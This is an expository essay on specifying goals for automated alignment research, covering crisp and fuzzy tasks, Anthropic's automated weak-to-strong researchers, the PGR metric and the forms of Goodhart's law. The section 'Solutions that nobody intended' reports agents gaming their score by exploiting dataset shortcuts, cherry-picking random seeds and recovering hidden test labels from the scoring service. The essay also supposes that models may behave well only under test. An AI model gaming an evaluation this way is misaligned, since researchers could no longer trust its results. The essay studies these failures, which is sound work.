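# Goal specification in automated research when success criteria are not given in advance

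## Research with and without a given measure of success

Goal specification in automated research means stating what a piece of research should achieve, precisely enough that an AI system can search for it. AI agents, which are language models that write code, run it and act on the results over many steps, can now run long research loops on their own if someone gives them a score to improve. Much research has no such score, because the researcher starts from a question or a worry, and deciding what would count as an answer is a large part of the work. This difficulty is acute in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Alignment research aims to produce a powerful model that will do no serious harm once people rely on it, and nobody can measure that directly beforehand.

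A laboratory could ask the same agent to "raise this model's score on this test set" or to "find out whether this model is honest". The test-set assignment is complete as it stands because it specifies the system, the quantity and the direction in which the quantity should move. The agent can begin at once by hill-climbing, which means proposing a change, rerunning the test, keeping the change if the score rose, and repeating the process.

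The honesty assignment names a system and little else, so whoever carries it out must decide what to measure, which systems to test, and what result would settle the matter. A model might never state a falsehood yet mislead by leaving things out, or it might give a true answer with an account of its reasoning unrelated to how it reached that answer, so two sensible measures of honesty can rank the same models differently. The released model is the obvious candidate for testing, but researchers learn more about a lie detector from models they have deliberately trained to lie, because there they know the right answer. A model might tell no lies in a thousand test questions because it is honest, because it lies only when it has something to gain, or because it lies only when it sees no sign of a test. The assignment does not specify how far the investigation must rule out the last two explanations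 before it may stop.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also uses the honesty question as an example. Its "true task" is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. Since nobody can easily grade such designs, a developer might train the agent on a related task that is easier to supervise, such as predicting the outcomes of existing honesty evaluations, and hope that the skill carries over. The paper calls this easier task a training proxy. But if the existing evaluations do not reliably measure honesty, an agent that predicts them perfectly may have learned little about honesty.

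People can score honesty numerically. Anthropic, the AI company, did something similar for its automated researchers, which train models against failures such as deception. Their score is the fraction of the gap between baseline and perfect performance that a method closes. With such a score, the honesty assignment looks much like the test-set assignment. But somebody chose the tests that define "perfect" before the agent started, and whether a rising score means a more honest model depends on that choice.

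### The research loop

A research project repeats a loop of roughly seven steps, whoever carries it out. A metric supplied at the start settles some of these steps but doesn't affect others.

1. Choose a question. The metric narrows this to "what would raise the number?"
2. Choose a measure. This includes a success criterion, which is a rule that says whether or how far the research has achieved its aim, and an evaluator, which is the program, model or person that turns an output into a score or verdict. The metric settles this step entirely.
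3. Propose something to try. This stays open, and it is where an agent's ideas matter.
4. Execute the proposal: write the code, run the experiment, collect the data. The metric leaves this open too, though much of it is ordinary engineering.
5. Score the result. The evaluator does this automatically.
6. Select what to keep. The metric settles this as well, since the agent keeps whatever scored higher.
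7. Interpret what the result means for the original aim. The metric does not settle this.

A research loop can run thousands of times overnight if its steps need no human decision. This is possible when the task is outcome-gradable, meaning that an evaluator can score the result directly without anyone judging how the agent reached it. People still have to interpret the results. A metric is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for people's actual aim, and a score can rise in ways that do not serve that aim (reward hacking). A common precaution is a held-out test, an evaluation run after the search that the researcher does not see during it, but someone has to choose this second measure too.

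Social scientists call the second step "operationalization," which means turning an abstract concept into something a researcher can observe and measure. Alex Tamkin borrows the term in lecture slides on machine learning and remarks that the field has largely left this work to the people who create benchmarks, the shared test sets on which researchers compare models. A researcher who works on an existing benchmark inherits its creators' choice of what to measure and may never have to think about it.

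Bowkis and colleagues sketch how the division of work between people and agents changes as automation proceeds. Early on, people set the targets and research directions and judge whether results will hold outside the experimental setting, while agents optimise against metrics, build test environments and monitor models for bad behaviour. Later, the agents propose new research paradigms and new metrics. One example of a metric is performance gap recovered (PGR), which human researchers invented for experiments in which a weak model supervises a strong one. PGR is the share of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's ceiling that a training method closes. At the later stage, an agent would invent such measures itself, and people would act more like a funding body that reads its grantees' reports.

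The division of labour between specifying research and executing it is not entirely clean, because work that looks mechanical can involve small choices about what to measure and how to interpret results. In red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, an agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct a test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present what it found. These decisions affect whether the experiment as a whole is valid.

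### Specification and verification

When no one has supplied a metric, both specification and verification can go wrong, and the two are easy to confuse. Specification is stating the aim precisely enough to direct a search. Verification is checking whether a result meets the aim. A post on the forum LessWrong about testing agents on everyday software work, *benchmarking real work*, similarly distinguishes tasks that are hard to evaluate because the goal is unclear from tasks where people know the goal but find it hard to check whether the agent reached it.

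A forecast of the year in which an event will happen is easy to specify but hard to verify. There is one right answer, and everyone can agree in advance on how to score the forecast. But nobody can score it until the year arrives, so the scoring rule does not help someone who must decide today whether the forecast is good.

Recognizing a bus in a picture, by contrast, is easy for people but hard to specify. Anyone who tried to write a rule for which patterns of pixels contain a bus would either fail or produce one that misclassifies cases such as toy buses and bus shelters. The missing rule does little harm here, because a system can learn from pictures that people have labeled, given enough of them.

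Many discussions of AI oversight begin with the difficulty of producing an answer, which is different from the difficulty of checking one. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains this difference in its textbook using computational complexity, where computer scientists classify problems by how hard it is to find a solution and how hard it is to check one. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, claimed in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that checking is also easier than generating in academic research, including alignment research. If he is right, people can supervise agents that are better researchers than they are. However, problems in complexity theory come with a rule for what counts as a correct solution. For a question like "is this model honest?", a reviewer has to work out the rule as well as apply it, and the ease of checking proofs or signatures is little evidence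 of how hard that will be.

A commenter on another LessWrong post, *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, gives an example in which the specification fails before verification can start. A person asks an AI system to design a fusion power generator. The commenter worries that the person does not understand what they want in enough detail to ask the right questions about the design, let alone evaluate it. Better checking tools would not solve this problem, because the person would still have to know which properties to check.

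### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The most common terms for this distinction, crisp and fuzzy tasks, come from Leike (2024). Bowkis and colleagues adopt them and treat the distinction as a spectrum. In their account, a crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

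Their other example of a fuzzy task is identifying the objects in an image. This fits the definition awkwardly, since experts rarely disagree about whether an image contains a bus. The example shows that "fuzzy" covers both aims that are hard to write down and results that are hard to judge. They therefore divide fuzzy tasks by how easy they are to supervise. Some are easy to supervise because people recognise a good answer even if they cannot say what makes it good. They put writing in this group and suggest that models do well at it because human feedback is a dependable training signal. Others are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed.

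A laboratory can reduce random mistakes by hiring more reviewers and averaging their judgments, but this does not remove systematic mistakes that all the reviewers share. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed must carry light waves. Physicists widely accepted it despite the lack of evidence, until the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. In their view, researchers are also prone to shared mistakes when deciding what an alignment experiment should measure and how far the result bears on the real question, when steering a whole body of research, and when combining many pieces of evidence that share hidden assumptions.

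A task can also move along the spectrum as models improve. In another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike lists questions that may lack "one crisp, correct answer", such as which of two replies is less offensive, whether a statement is true, or whether someone came to harm during an agent's long series of actions. He says developers can currently pay people to answer them, but that this will eventually stop working. CeSIA's textbook defines scalable oversight in terms of that later situation, as the family of techniques that aim to provide a training signal on fuzzy tasks too complex for even experts to evaluate.

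The table places six tasks according to whether someone can state the criterion and whether people can judge the result.

| Task | Can someone state the criterion? | Can people judge the result reliably? |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a model's score on a fixed test set | Yes, the score is the criterion | Yes, by running the test |
| Prove a given theorem | Yes, a valid proof | Mostly, and a proof-checking program can help |
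| Say whether an image contains a bus | Not as a precise rule | Yes, at a glance |
| Write a good essay | Only loosely | Fairly well |
| Predict the year of a named event | Yes | Not before the event |
| Forecast how a future AI model will behave | No | No |

The entry for proofs is qualified with "mostly" because current models have produced mathematical proofs that were compelling and false, according to work cited by Bowkis and colleagues. A task can therefore have a perfectly clear criterion and still mislead a human reader. The forecast about a future model is the hardest of the six to judge. It is unclear which behaviours count, in which situations, and how rare a failure would have to be for the forecast to have been right. The evidence comes from weaker models, and experts disagree about how much it shows. The remedies that work for other entries in the table are also of little use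 here. People cannot label examples of a model that does not exist yet, and waiting to see whether the forecast was right can be unsafe, because they may only find out from the harm itself.

It is hard to know how much ordinary work falls in the lower rows, partly because, as *benchmarking real work* points out, fuzzy tasks are expensive to grade and so rarely get into benchmarks. The post also argues that models do better on tasks where they can tell for themselves whether they have succeeded, and concludes that benchmark results probably overstate what agents can do on long real projects. Its evidence for the claim about models is what it calls "common lore", some strong results on automatically checked tasks, and anecdotes about manually graded work. The direction of the bias seems right, but the post does not estimate its size.

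### Kinds of research, by how people judge them

The terms "crisp" and "fuzzy" describe single tasks. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) instead sorts whole areas of research by how people can evaluate the work.

He calls the easiest group "number go up". The main question in this group is whether a metric improved. His standard example is a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts internet text. This kind of work is very common in research that makes AI systems more capable, and alignment research includes some too, such as trying to lower the rate at which a model flatters its users.

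In normal science, people ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was worth running, whether an interpretation fits the rest of the data, and what to try next. Carlsmith nonetheless thinks that humanity has a strong record of judging such work. He credits empirical feedback loops, in which researchers repeatedly test an idea against data and revise or drop it, and formal methods such as mathematical proof, which people check fairly well even without a computer. He notes that sciences seem to get weaker where these are missing. Economists often cannot run controlled experiments, and disputes in theoretical physics persist when the rival theories make no testable predictions. Much alignment research is normal science by this standard, and he considers it well placed because researchers can inspect and rerun a model far more freely than a neuroscientist can a brain.

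The remaining category is conceptual research, which can be evaluated only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's central examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. Within alignment, he includes attempts to define agency, analysis of threats from systems that do not exist yet, and the construction of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. Questions in futurism do have true answers, but those answers are not available when someone has to judge the work. People disagree persistently in all these fields, and Carlsmith takes that as a reason to distrust human evaluation in them, though he allows that philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which conclusions are true.

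One commenter on the essay objected that the three-way split is an unnecessary distraction, and that only the spectrum from easily verified to hard-to-verify progress matters. The commenter argued that gifted scientists often see the truth early, from hints and a sense of what is plausible. Science moves on because they can later gather evidence that nobody can reasonably resist, while bad ideas persist in philosophy because gifted philosophers cannot gather such evidence. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but replied that one still has to explain what makes some work easier to verify, and that feedback loops and formal methods are among the most important factors.

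His reply seems right to me as far as it goes.

The list of factors gives a developer something to look for in a new field, which a ranking by difficulty alone would not. But both sides were arguing about verification. Neither the single spectrum nor the list of factors covers a project like the honesty assignment, where many experiments are easy to run but it is hard to say which of them would answer the question.

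Another commenter came closer to that problem with a case from neuroscience. Two published figures for how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed after release were roughly one millisecond and ten milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. The commenter argued that the figures differed because one experiment did not measure what the researchers thought it did, and that noticing such a mistake takes conceptual work even within normal science. Carlsmith replied that his categories concern how people evaluate a claim, whatever thinking produced it. His essay makes the same point about relativity, which was an enormous conceptual advance but does not count as conceptual research in his sense, because predictions and mathematics could test it. The commenter was not satisfied. A person can usually check an AI system's report that an analysis lacks some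 key idea, but a report that nothing is missing gives them nothing to check.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, divides the field into three kinds of work. Empirical alignment research designs and runs experiments for a given notion of the aim. Conceptual alignment research tries to improve the understanding of the aim itself, including how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes particular systems more aligned, for instance by auditing their training data, and is closer to engineering than to science.

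Cotton-Barratt groups the design of metrics and benchmarks with conceptual work, though he acknowledges that in current practice it is tightly bound up with empirical research and is often the hardest part of it. He does so because metric design, like other conceptual work, lacks a verifiable signal of what constitutes progress, which makes it hard to automate. An agent can find out by experiment which training method raises an honesty score, but it can't find out in the same way whether one measure of honesty is better than another unless someone has already settled what a good measure would look like. He expects agents to automate the empirical part first, as a by-product of automating AI research in general, and infers that specifying target metrics well becomes more valuable in the meantime.

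Leike is more hopeful about how much of the field researchers can measure numerically. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he calls automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task and admits that his team made little progress on such tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. But he denies that this must block automation. He says researchers can already score several areas with PGR, and the alignment of released models with automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the transcript. In other areas, he says, they could probably write a rubric (a list of weighted criteria for a judge to apply), let agents optimise against it, and revise it until it became hard to cheat. He adds that his colleagues spend only a very small fraction of their research time on decisions of taste.

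That last observation is compatible with Cotton-Barratt's view that designing the metric is often the hardest part, since a decision made in an afternoon can guide a year of experiments. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a flaw in a metric carries over into all the later research that optimises against it.

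## Automated research against a single metric

Agents can already do much of the research on alignment problems that come with a usable score. For example, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe giving nine AI agents an open problem, a score to raise and about five days to work. Two of the researchers had already spent a week on the same problem and reached 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means full success. The agents, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), reached 0.97. They could make this progress because people had already done a good deal of specification work, which the scores don't reflect.

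### Weak teachers and strong students

The agents had to find a way to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) proposed this task in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a stand-in for a problem that nobody could study directly. Developers align chat models largely by asking people to rate outputs and then reinforcing the highly rated ones. That works as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, its users may be unable to tell whether the code is safe to run or whether the model answers questions about it honestly, which would make them weak supervisors of a strong system. Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, therefore used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the future model.

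It isn't obvious that this should work, because training pushes the strong model (the student) to copy the weak model's labels, including the wrong ones. The hope is that the student already has most of the information it needs. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. In that case, the weak model's labels only have to indicate which question the student should answer, and they can do that even if some are wrong.

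In early experiments by Burns and colleagues, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half of the performance gap between the two models on standard language tasks. When the task was to predict which of several chat replies people prefer, models trained on a weaker model's labels usually closed only about a tenth of the gap.

The stand-in also differs from the real problem in ways that probably make the results look better. Future models will be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy their human supervisors' mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied those of a small model. Many of the test tasks also probably appeared in some form in the strong models' training text. A superhuman skill may not appear in any text, so a weak supervisor might find it harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues raise both points.

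### Performance gap recovered

PGR, the score in these experiments, combines three accuracies on the same test questions. The first is the accuracy of the weak teacher, a small model trained on correct labels. The second is the accuracy of the student, a large model trained on the teacher's labels. The third is the ceiling, which is the accuracy of another copy of the large model trained on correct labels.

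$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher answers 60% of the questions correctly and the ceiling model 80%, a gap of 20 points. A student at 64.6% has gained 4.6 of those points, so its score is 4.6 / 20 = 0.23. A student at 79.4% scores 19.4 / 20 = 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) and other papers in the area use the same procedure and formula.

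A student with a PGR of 1 is only as accurate as the ceiling model, which in the example still gets a fifth of the questions wrong. The score also becomes unstable when the gap is small. One extra point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR when the gap is 20 points, but 0.25 when the gap is 4 points, where a chance fluctuation could be mistaken for a discovery.

The most important limitation of performance gap recovered (PGR) is that computing its ceiling requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues point out that these labels would be missing in the situation they care about, where models solve tasks that people cannot evaluate. Researchers can therefore measure PGR only on problems where they have correct labels and don't need weak supervision.

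### What people decided before the agents began

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same experiment, acknowledges that the team deliberately chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success.

| Decision | What people chose |
|---|---|
| Metric | PGR on test questions whose labels the agents could not see |
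| Models | Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, two small, freely available models |
| Datasets | Three yes-or-no tasks: which of two chat replies is better, whether a mathematical answer is correct, whether a program is correct |
| Test splits | For each task, one set of questions like the training data and another from different sources or at a harder level |
| Dataset for the search | Chat only, with mathematics and coding kept for later checks |
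| Scoring | A remote service that accepted predictions and returned a PGR, with no limit on submissions |
| Starting directions | A short, vague research direction for each agent |
| Tools | Working code for the earlier methods, a shared forum for findings and a store for code |

Each row took some judgement. Wen and colleagues wanted a pair of models with a substantial gap between them, a teacher that did better than guessing, and a student small enough to train in under two hours. They checked that a model could not solve the tasks by remembering its training text. In the coding data, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that a student could not predict the label from the difficulty alone. With this setup, most existing methods scored only around 0.2, which left the agents plenty of room to improve.

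The researchers wrote part of the specification only after agents had exposed faults in an earlier version. Agents kept finding ways to do well on mathematics and coding without learning anything from the weak teacher or drawing on what the student already knew, so the researchers restricted the search to the chat data.

The researchers also required methods to use the teacher's labels or the student's own knowledge, but PGR depends only on the accuracy of the final predictions. An agent that obtained the right labels some other way would score just as well, so people had to enforce this rule by reviewing what the agents had done and disqualifying some entries.

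### What the agents achieved

The nine agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, worked in separate computing environments. Each could propose an idea, test it, analyse the result, read the others' findings and decide what to do next. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison with the two human researchers is less direct than the figures of 0.23 and 0.97 suggest. The researchers spent their seven days tuning four methods from earlier work: training the student on all the weak labels, training it only on the labels about which the teacher was confident, eliciting the student's own judgement without labels, and training the student to write critiques that would help the teacher. The agents started with working versions of these methods, could invent new ones, and had far more hours. They could also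 submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues concede that this made their test set "essentially" a validation set, meaning data used to compare versions of a method before the final test. The best score from many attempts on the same questions tends to overstate how well a method works.

Burns and colleagues had faced a milder form of this problem. They too checked their methods against correct labels during development, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of those checks.

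The agents' methods were nonetheless real pieces of machine learning research. One that scored 0.78 starts from the assumption that the teacher is more reliable on some examples than on others. It works roughly as follows:

1. Ask the student, before any training, which of two replies is better. Repeat the question in several wordings and with the replies in both orders, and record how strongly the student leans each way.
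2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, using its confidence and how far the student agrees with it.
3. Combine the teacher's label with the student's own leaning, using Bayes' rule, to get a probability that each reply is the better one. Where the teacher looks unreliable, the student's leaning counts for more.
4. Train the student on these revised labels, re-estimate the teacher's reliability with the trained student's predictions, and go round again.

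Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit how the student internally groups similar examples. The authors single out this method as "alien" but describe most of the ideas as intuitive and simple. They had expected many of the successful directions to fail.

The researchers also worried that the agents would raise the score by combining dozens of small tricks, which would make a method hard to reproduce elsewhere. To check for this, they tracked the length of the code and asked Claude to rate its complexity. Complexity and PGR rose together early in the search, but later PGR kept rising while complexity stayed about the same. This is mildly reassuring, though a short method can still depend on a peculiarity of one dataset.

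### Starting directions and the narrowing of ideas

A score lets an agent rank two finished methods, but the agent still has to decide where to look for the next one. Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. In one team, each agent received a different research direction, and in the other, the agents received none. The directions were brief, such as to try tools for inspecting a model's internals or to consider weighting some training examples more than others. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes a third direction, to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation (drawing out a model's knowledge without labels).

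The team with directions improved faster and finished higher. Without directions, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The researchers call this "entropy collapse", and the directions prevented it. To measure it, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods. At each point in the search they computed the Shannon entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of agents working in family $i$. $H$ is 0 if all nine agents work in the same family and about 3.2 bits if each works in a different one.

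More detailed guidance led to worse results. When the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the search went much worse, partly because the pool leaned heavily towards self-training and partly because many ideas that sounded principled did not work. A fixed workflow (propose, plan, write code, test, train, analyse) also did worse than no workflow. Without one, the agents would first run a small experiment to check whether an idea's main assumption held. The researchers saw this in development runs, which they did not repeat at full scale. Varied starting points may not always help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's later paper on other alignment failures, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, found that five different human ideas broadened the search only briefly and did not improve its result.

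According to Anthropic, the agents without directions still reached almost three times the human score, so the directions were the easiest human contribution to do without. If the researchers had removed the metric, the test labels or the scoring service, the agents would have had no score to improve. The experiment is therefore evidence against Clark's view that setting directions was people's only meaningful role in this research, and that the important question is when machines will be able to do it well themselves.

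### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The scores on the chat data cannot show whether the agents' methods were general or suited only to one pair of models and one dataset. The researchers therefore applied two of the leading methods to mathematics and coding. They allowed themselves to adjust numerical settings but not to add or remove parts of the methods.

The top-scoring method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it still scored about twice as high as the best human-tuned method. The mathematics score is better evidence than the 0.97, because repeated attempts on the chat test questions could not have tuned a method to mathematics. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding. It relied heavily on the student's judgements before training, and the student was much weaker at judging programs.

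In the test closest to practical use, the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training infrastructure, using a dataset about which chat replies are more helpful. The method raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify it as the method based on Bayes' rule, which had scored 0.78. They do not report a production test of the method that scored 0.97. Several accounts, including Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nevertheless report the result as a failure of the agents' best method.

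The method probably failed on the production data because it needs the untrained student to lean clearly towards one reply or the other, and the student's leanings were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the model's judgement properly, since they asked it to choose between "A" and "B" in a single token without reasoning first. A single attempt with one method is weak evidence that automated research fails at scale, and no evidence that it succeeds. Wen and colleagues also say that their agents' ideas tend to exploit structure in the particular models and data the agents worked with.

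A production team would judge a method by more than its accuracy, for example by whether it uses hardware efficiently and fits existing systems. Wen and colleagues call these criteria "fuzzy rewards", and PGR includes none of them.

### Solutions that nobody intended

The agents also found ways to raise PGR that had nothing to do with weak supervision, which is reward hacking. Some used shortcuts in the datasets. In the mathematics task, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher. In the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Other agents trained the same model many times with different random seeds and kept the version that scored best by chance. Agents also recovered some of the hidden test labels from the scoring service.

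A sensible engineer would normally run a program to find out whether it works. This was cheating here only because the researchers wanted to learn about weak supervision and had not managed to make the score reflect that goal.

The researchers had not predicted any of these solutions before they ran the agents. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten across hundreds of hours of search. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks again.

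Machine learning researchers often test a method on data that differ from the training data, assuming that shortcuts will stop working there. This precaution failed on mathematics and coding. Methods that exploited patterns in the dataset also did well on the harder test questions, evidently because those questions shared the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend letting agents work on several domains at once and then testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

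Anthropic says that the team detected and disqualified these entries, so they do not account for the main result. The team could catch them because people could still follow what the agents had done. The researchers report that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than devising such solutions would have. They do not expect this to last if developers reward agents only for outcomes, and they suggest training agents to keep their work legible.

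### Evaluation and research taste

Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical on problems whose outcomes can be graded, and that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. They want metrics, data and models on which agents can reliably improve their results without overfitting, or tailoring their methods to quirks of the test. Their own experience supports this, since an hour of an agent's research cost $22, while the researchers put substantial effort into three datasets and still had to withdraw two of them from the search.

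They also doubt that agents need research taste, the intuitive sense of which ideas are worth trying. If good taste just means picking directions that turn out to score well, they argue, a wide enough range of attempts that each take few resources may serve the same purpose. They give the example of a method that estimates the probability that each label is correct, which might sound very elegant yet do worse than simply training a model on its own outputs.

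That argument is reasonable for this experiment, where each training run took less than two hours and was scored automatically. It gets weaker as experiments become slower or more expensive, because an agent that can run only five has to choose them well. It also doesn't cover the choice of models and datasets, for which no score existed. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper, is more cautious in *Alignment is not solved*, where he acknowledges that fuzzy tasks such as applying research taste could still become the bottleneck.

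The team also chose weak-to-strong supervision because, if agents found a method that worked across many domains, developers could use it to train agents on fuzzier work that people cannot grade reliably. Anthropic's example is the ability to scope a research project, which is itself part of specification. Developers could not use PGR to check the method on such work, because computing the ceiling requires known answers. They would have to test the method on tasks with known answers and then rely on it for tasks without them.

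## Why a high score can miss the goal

The weak-to-strong agents raised their score partly by inventing better training methods and partly by taking shortcuts. A search that keeps whatever scores highest will keep both. How much the highest score overstates what was achieved depends on how the score relates to the goal and how strongly the search optimizes for the score.

Researchers usually discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can produce this, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

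### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for luck. If a laboratory tests 150 training methods on a few hundred questions and keeps the top scorer, that method is probably good, but the questions probably also happened to suit it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable, since selecting on any inexact measure favours candidates whose error raises their score.

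In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the aim over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Suppose existing chat models that flatter their users less also give more accurate advice. An agent told to minimise flattery might produce a model that disagrees with everyone, including users who are right. The original observation was correct, but it included no models like this one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, compares this to the difference between interpolating within data and extrapolating beyond them. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as the search goes further.

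Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a measure without changing whatever made it a sign of the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model (a model that learns to predict human ratings) may reward length itself. Optimising for the reward model's score then produces longer answers that are no better.

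A longer answer has more chances to satisfy the items in a rubric, so OpenAI corrected for length on HealthBench, a benchmark of health advice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, compares five models. GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score, 64.2 out of 100, with answers that averaged about 4,200 characters, but it had the lowest score after the correction, 50.9. The corrected score is also only a rough proxy for quality, because the correction deducts about three points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, even when the extra text is useful.

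The adversarial form involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. In automated research, the research agent may game its score in a similar way, as some of the weak-to-strong agents did when they recovered hidden test labels from the scoring service. The model under study could also game the score, by behaving well only when it recognises a test. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture this form, because their models were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately. They warned that their results might not extend to models that could.

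### Choosing the best of 150

The regressional form is easy to calculate. Suppose a researcher scores 150 candidate methods and keeps the one with the highest score. Each method's score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is its true quality and $X$ is measurement error. $V$ and $X$ follow independent standard normal distributions (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

1. The variances add, so the scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.
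2. The largest of 150 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.65. The winning score therefore averages $2.65 \times 1.41 \approx 3.7$.
3. Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of any given score: $E[V \mid U = u] = u/2$. The winner's expected true quality is about 1.9.

So about half of the winning score is luck. Selection is still worthwhile, because a method picked at random would have an expected quality of 0, and even a researcher who could see true quality would average only 2.65.

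A larger search improves the winner's true quality only slowly. With 15,000 candidates, a hundred times as many, the winning score averages about 5.6 and the winner's true quality about 2.8, which is only 0.9 higher than before. Better measurement can take much less work. If the researcher scores each of the original 150 methods four times and averages the results, the error's standard deviation halves and the winner's expected quality rises to about 2.4. Averaging reduces only errors that change between measurements, such as the effect of a random seed in training. It would not reduce the error from wrong labels in a test set, which is the same every time.

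*Embedded Agency* suggests that the regressional form of Goodhart's law seems the easiest to overcome, because a researcher can use Bayes' rule to discount the score. In this example, that means halving every score. This corrects the estimate of the winner's quality but doesn't change which candidate wins, because the scores stay in the same order.

### When errors have heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but a scoring program's errors may not follow one. Suppose a bug adds 20 points to one candidate in a hundred, regardless of quality. Among 150 candidates, there is a 78% chance that at least one triggers the bug, and such a candidate will almost certainly win. If only one does, its expected true quality is 0, the same as that of a randomly chosen method. A larger search makes it more likely that a candidate wins because of the bug.

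Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse the general problem. They consider errors with a heavy tail, which means that the probability of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0.$$

When the sum of two such quantities is very large, the usual reason is that one of them is extreme, not that both are fairly large. Kwa and colleagues assume that error is independent of quality and has a (slightly stronger than) heavy tail, while quality has a sufficiently lighter one. They then prove that

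$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid X + V \ge t] = E[V].$$

If the error's tail shrinks too slowly, then as the researcher raises the score that a candidate must reach, the candidates that reach it become no better on average than candidates picked at random. If the tail shrinks fast enough, as a normal distribution's does, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of those candidates rises indefinitely. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail determines the outcome. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

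Kwa and colleagues mainly studied a common safeguard used in training chat models. Developers train the model to earn high scores from a reward model, and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between its new and old output distributions. The penalty is meant to keep the model in the range where the reward model is reliable. But if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the model could behave almost as before and very occasionally produce an output that mistakenly receives an enormous reward. If it earns a reward above $t$ with probability $c/t$, its average reward rises by about $c$ or more, while the KL penalty approaches zero as $t$ grows.

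In two openly available reward models, the measured rewards looked mostly light-tailed, which is somewhat reassuring, though one test was ambiguous. A direct search for text with extreme rewards found no reward large enough to cause the failure, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

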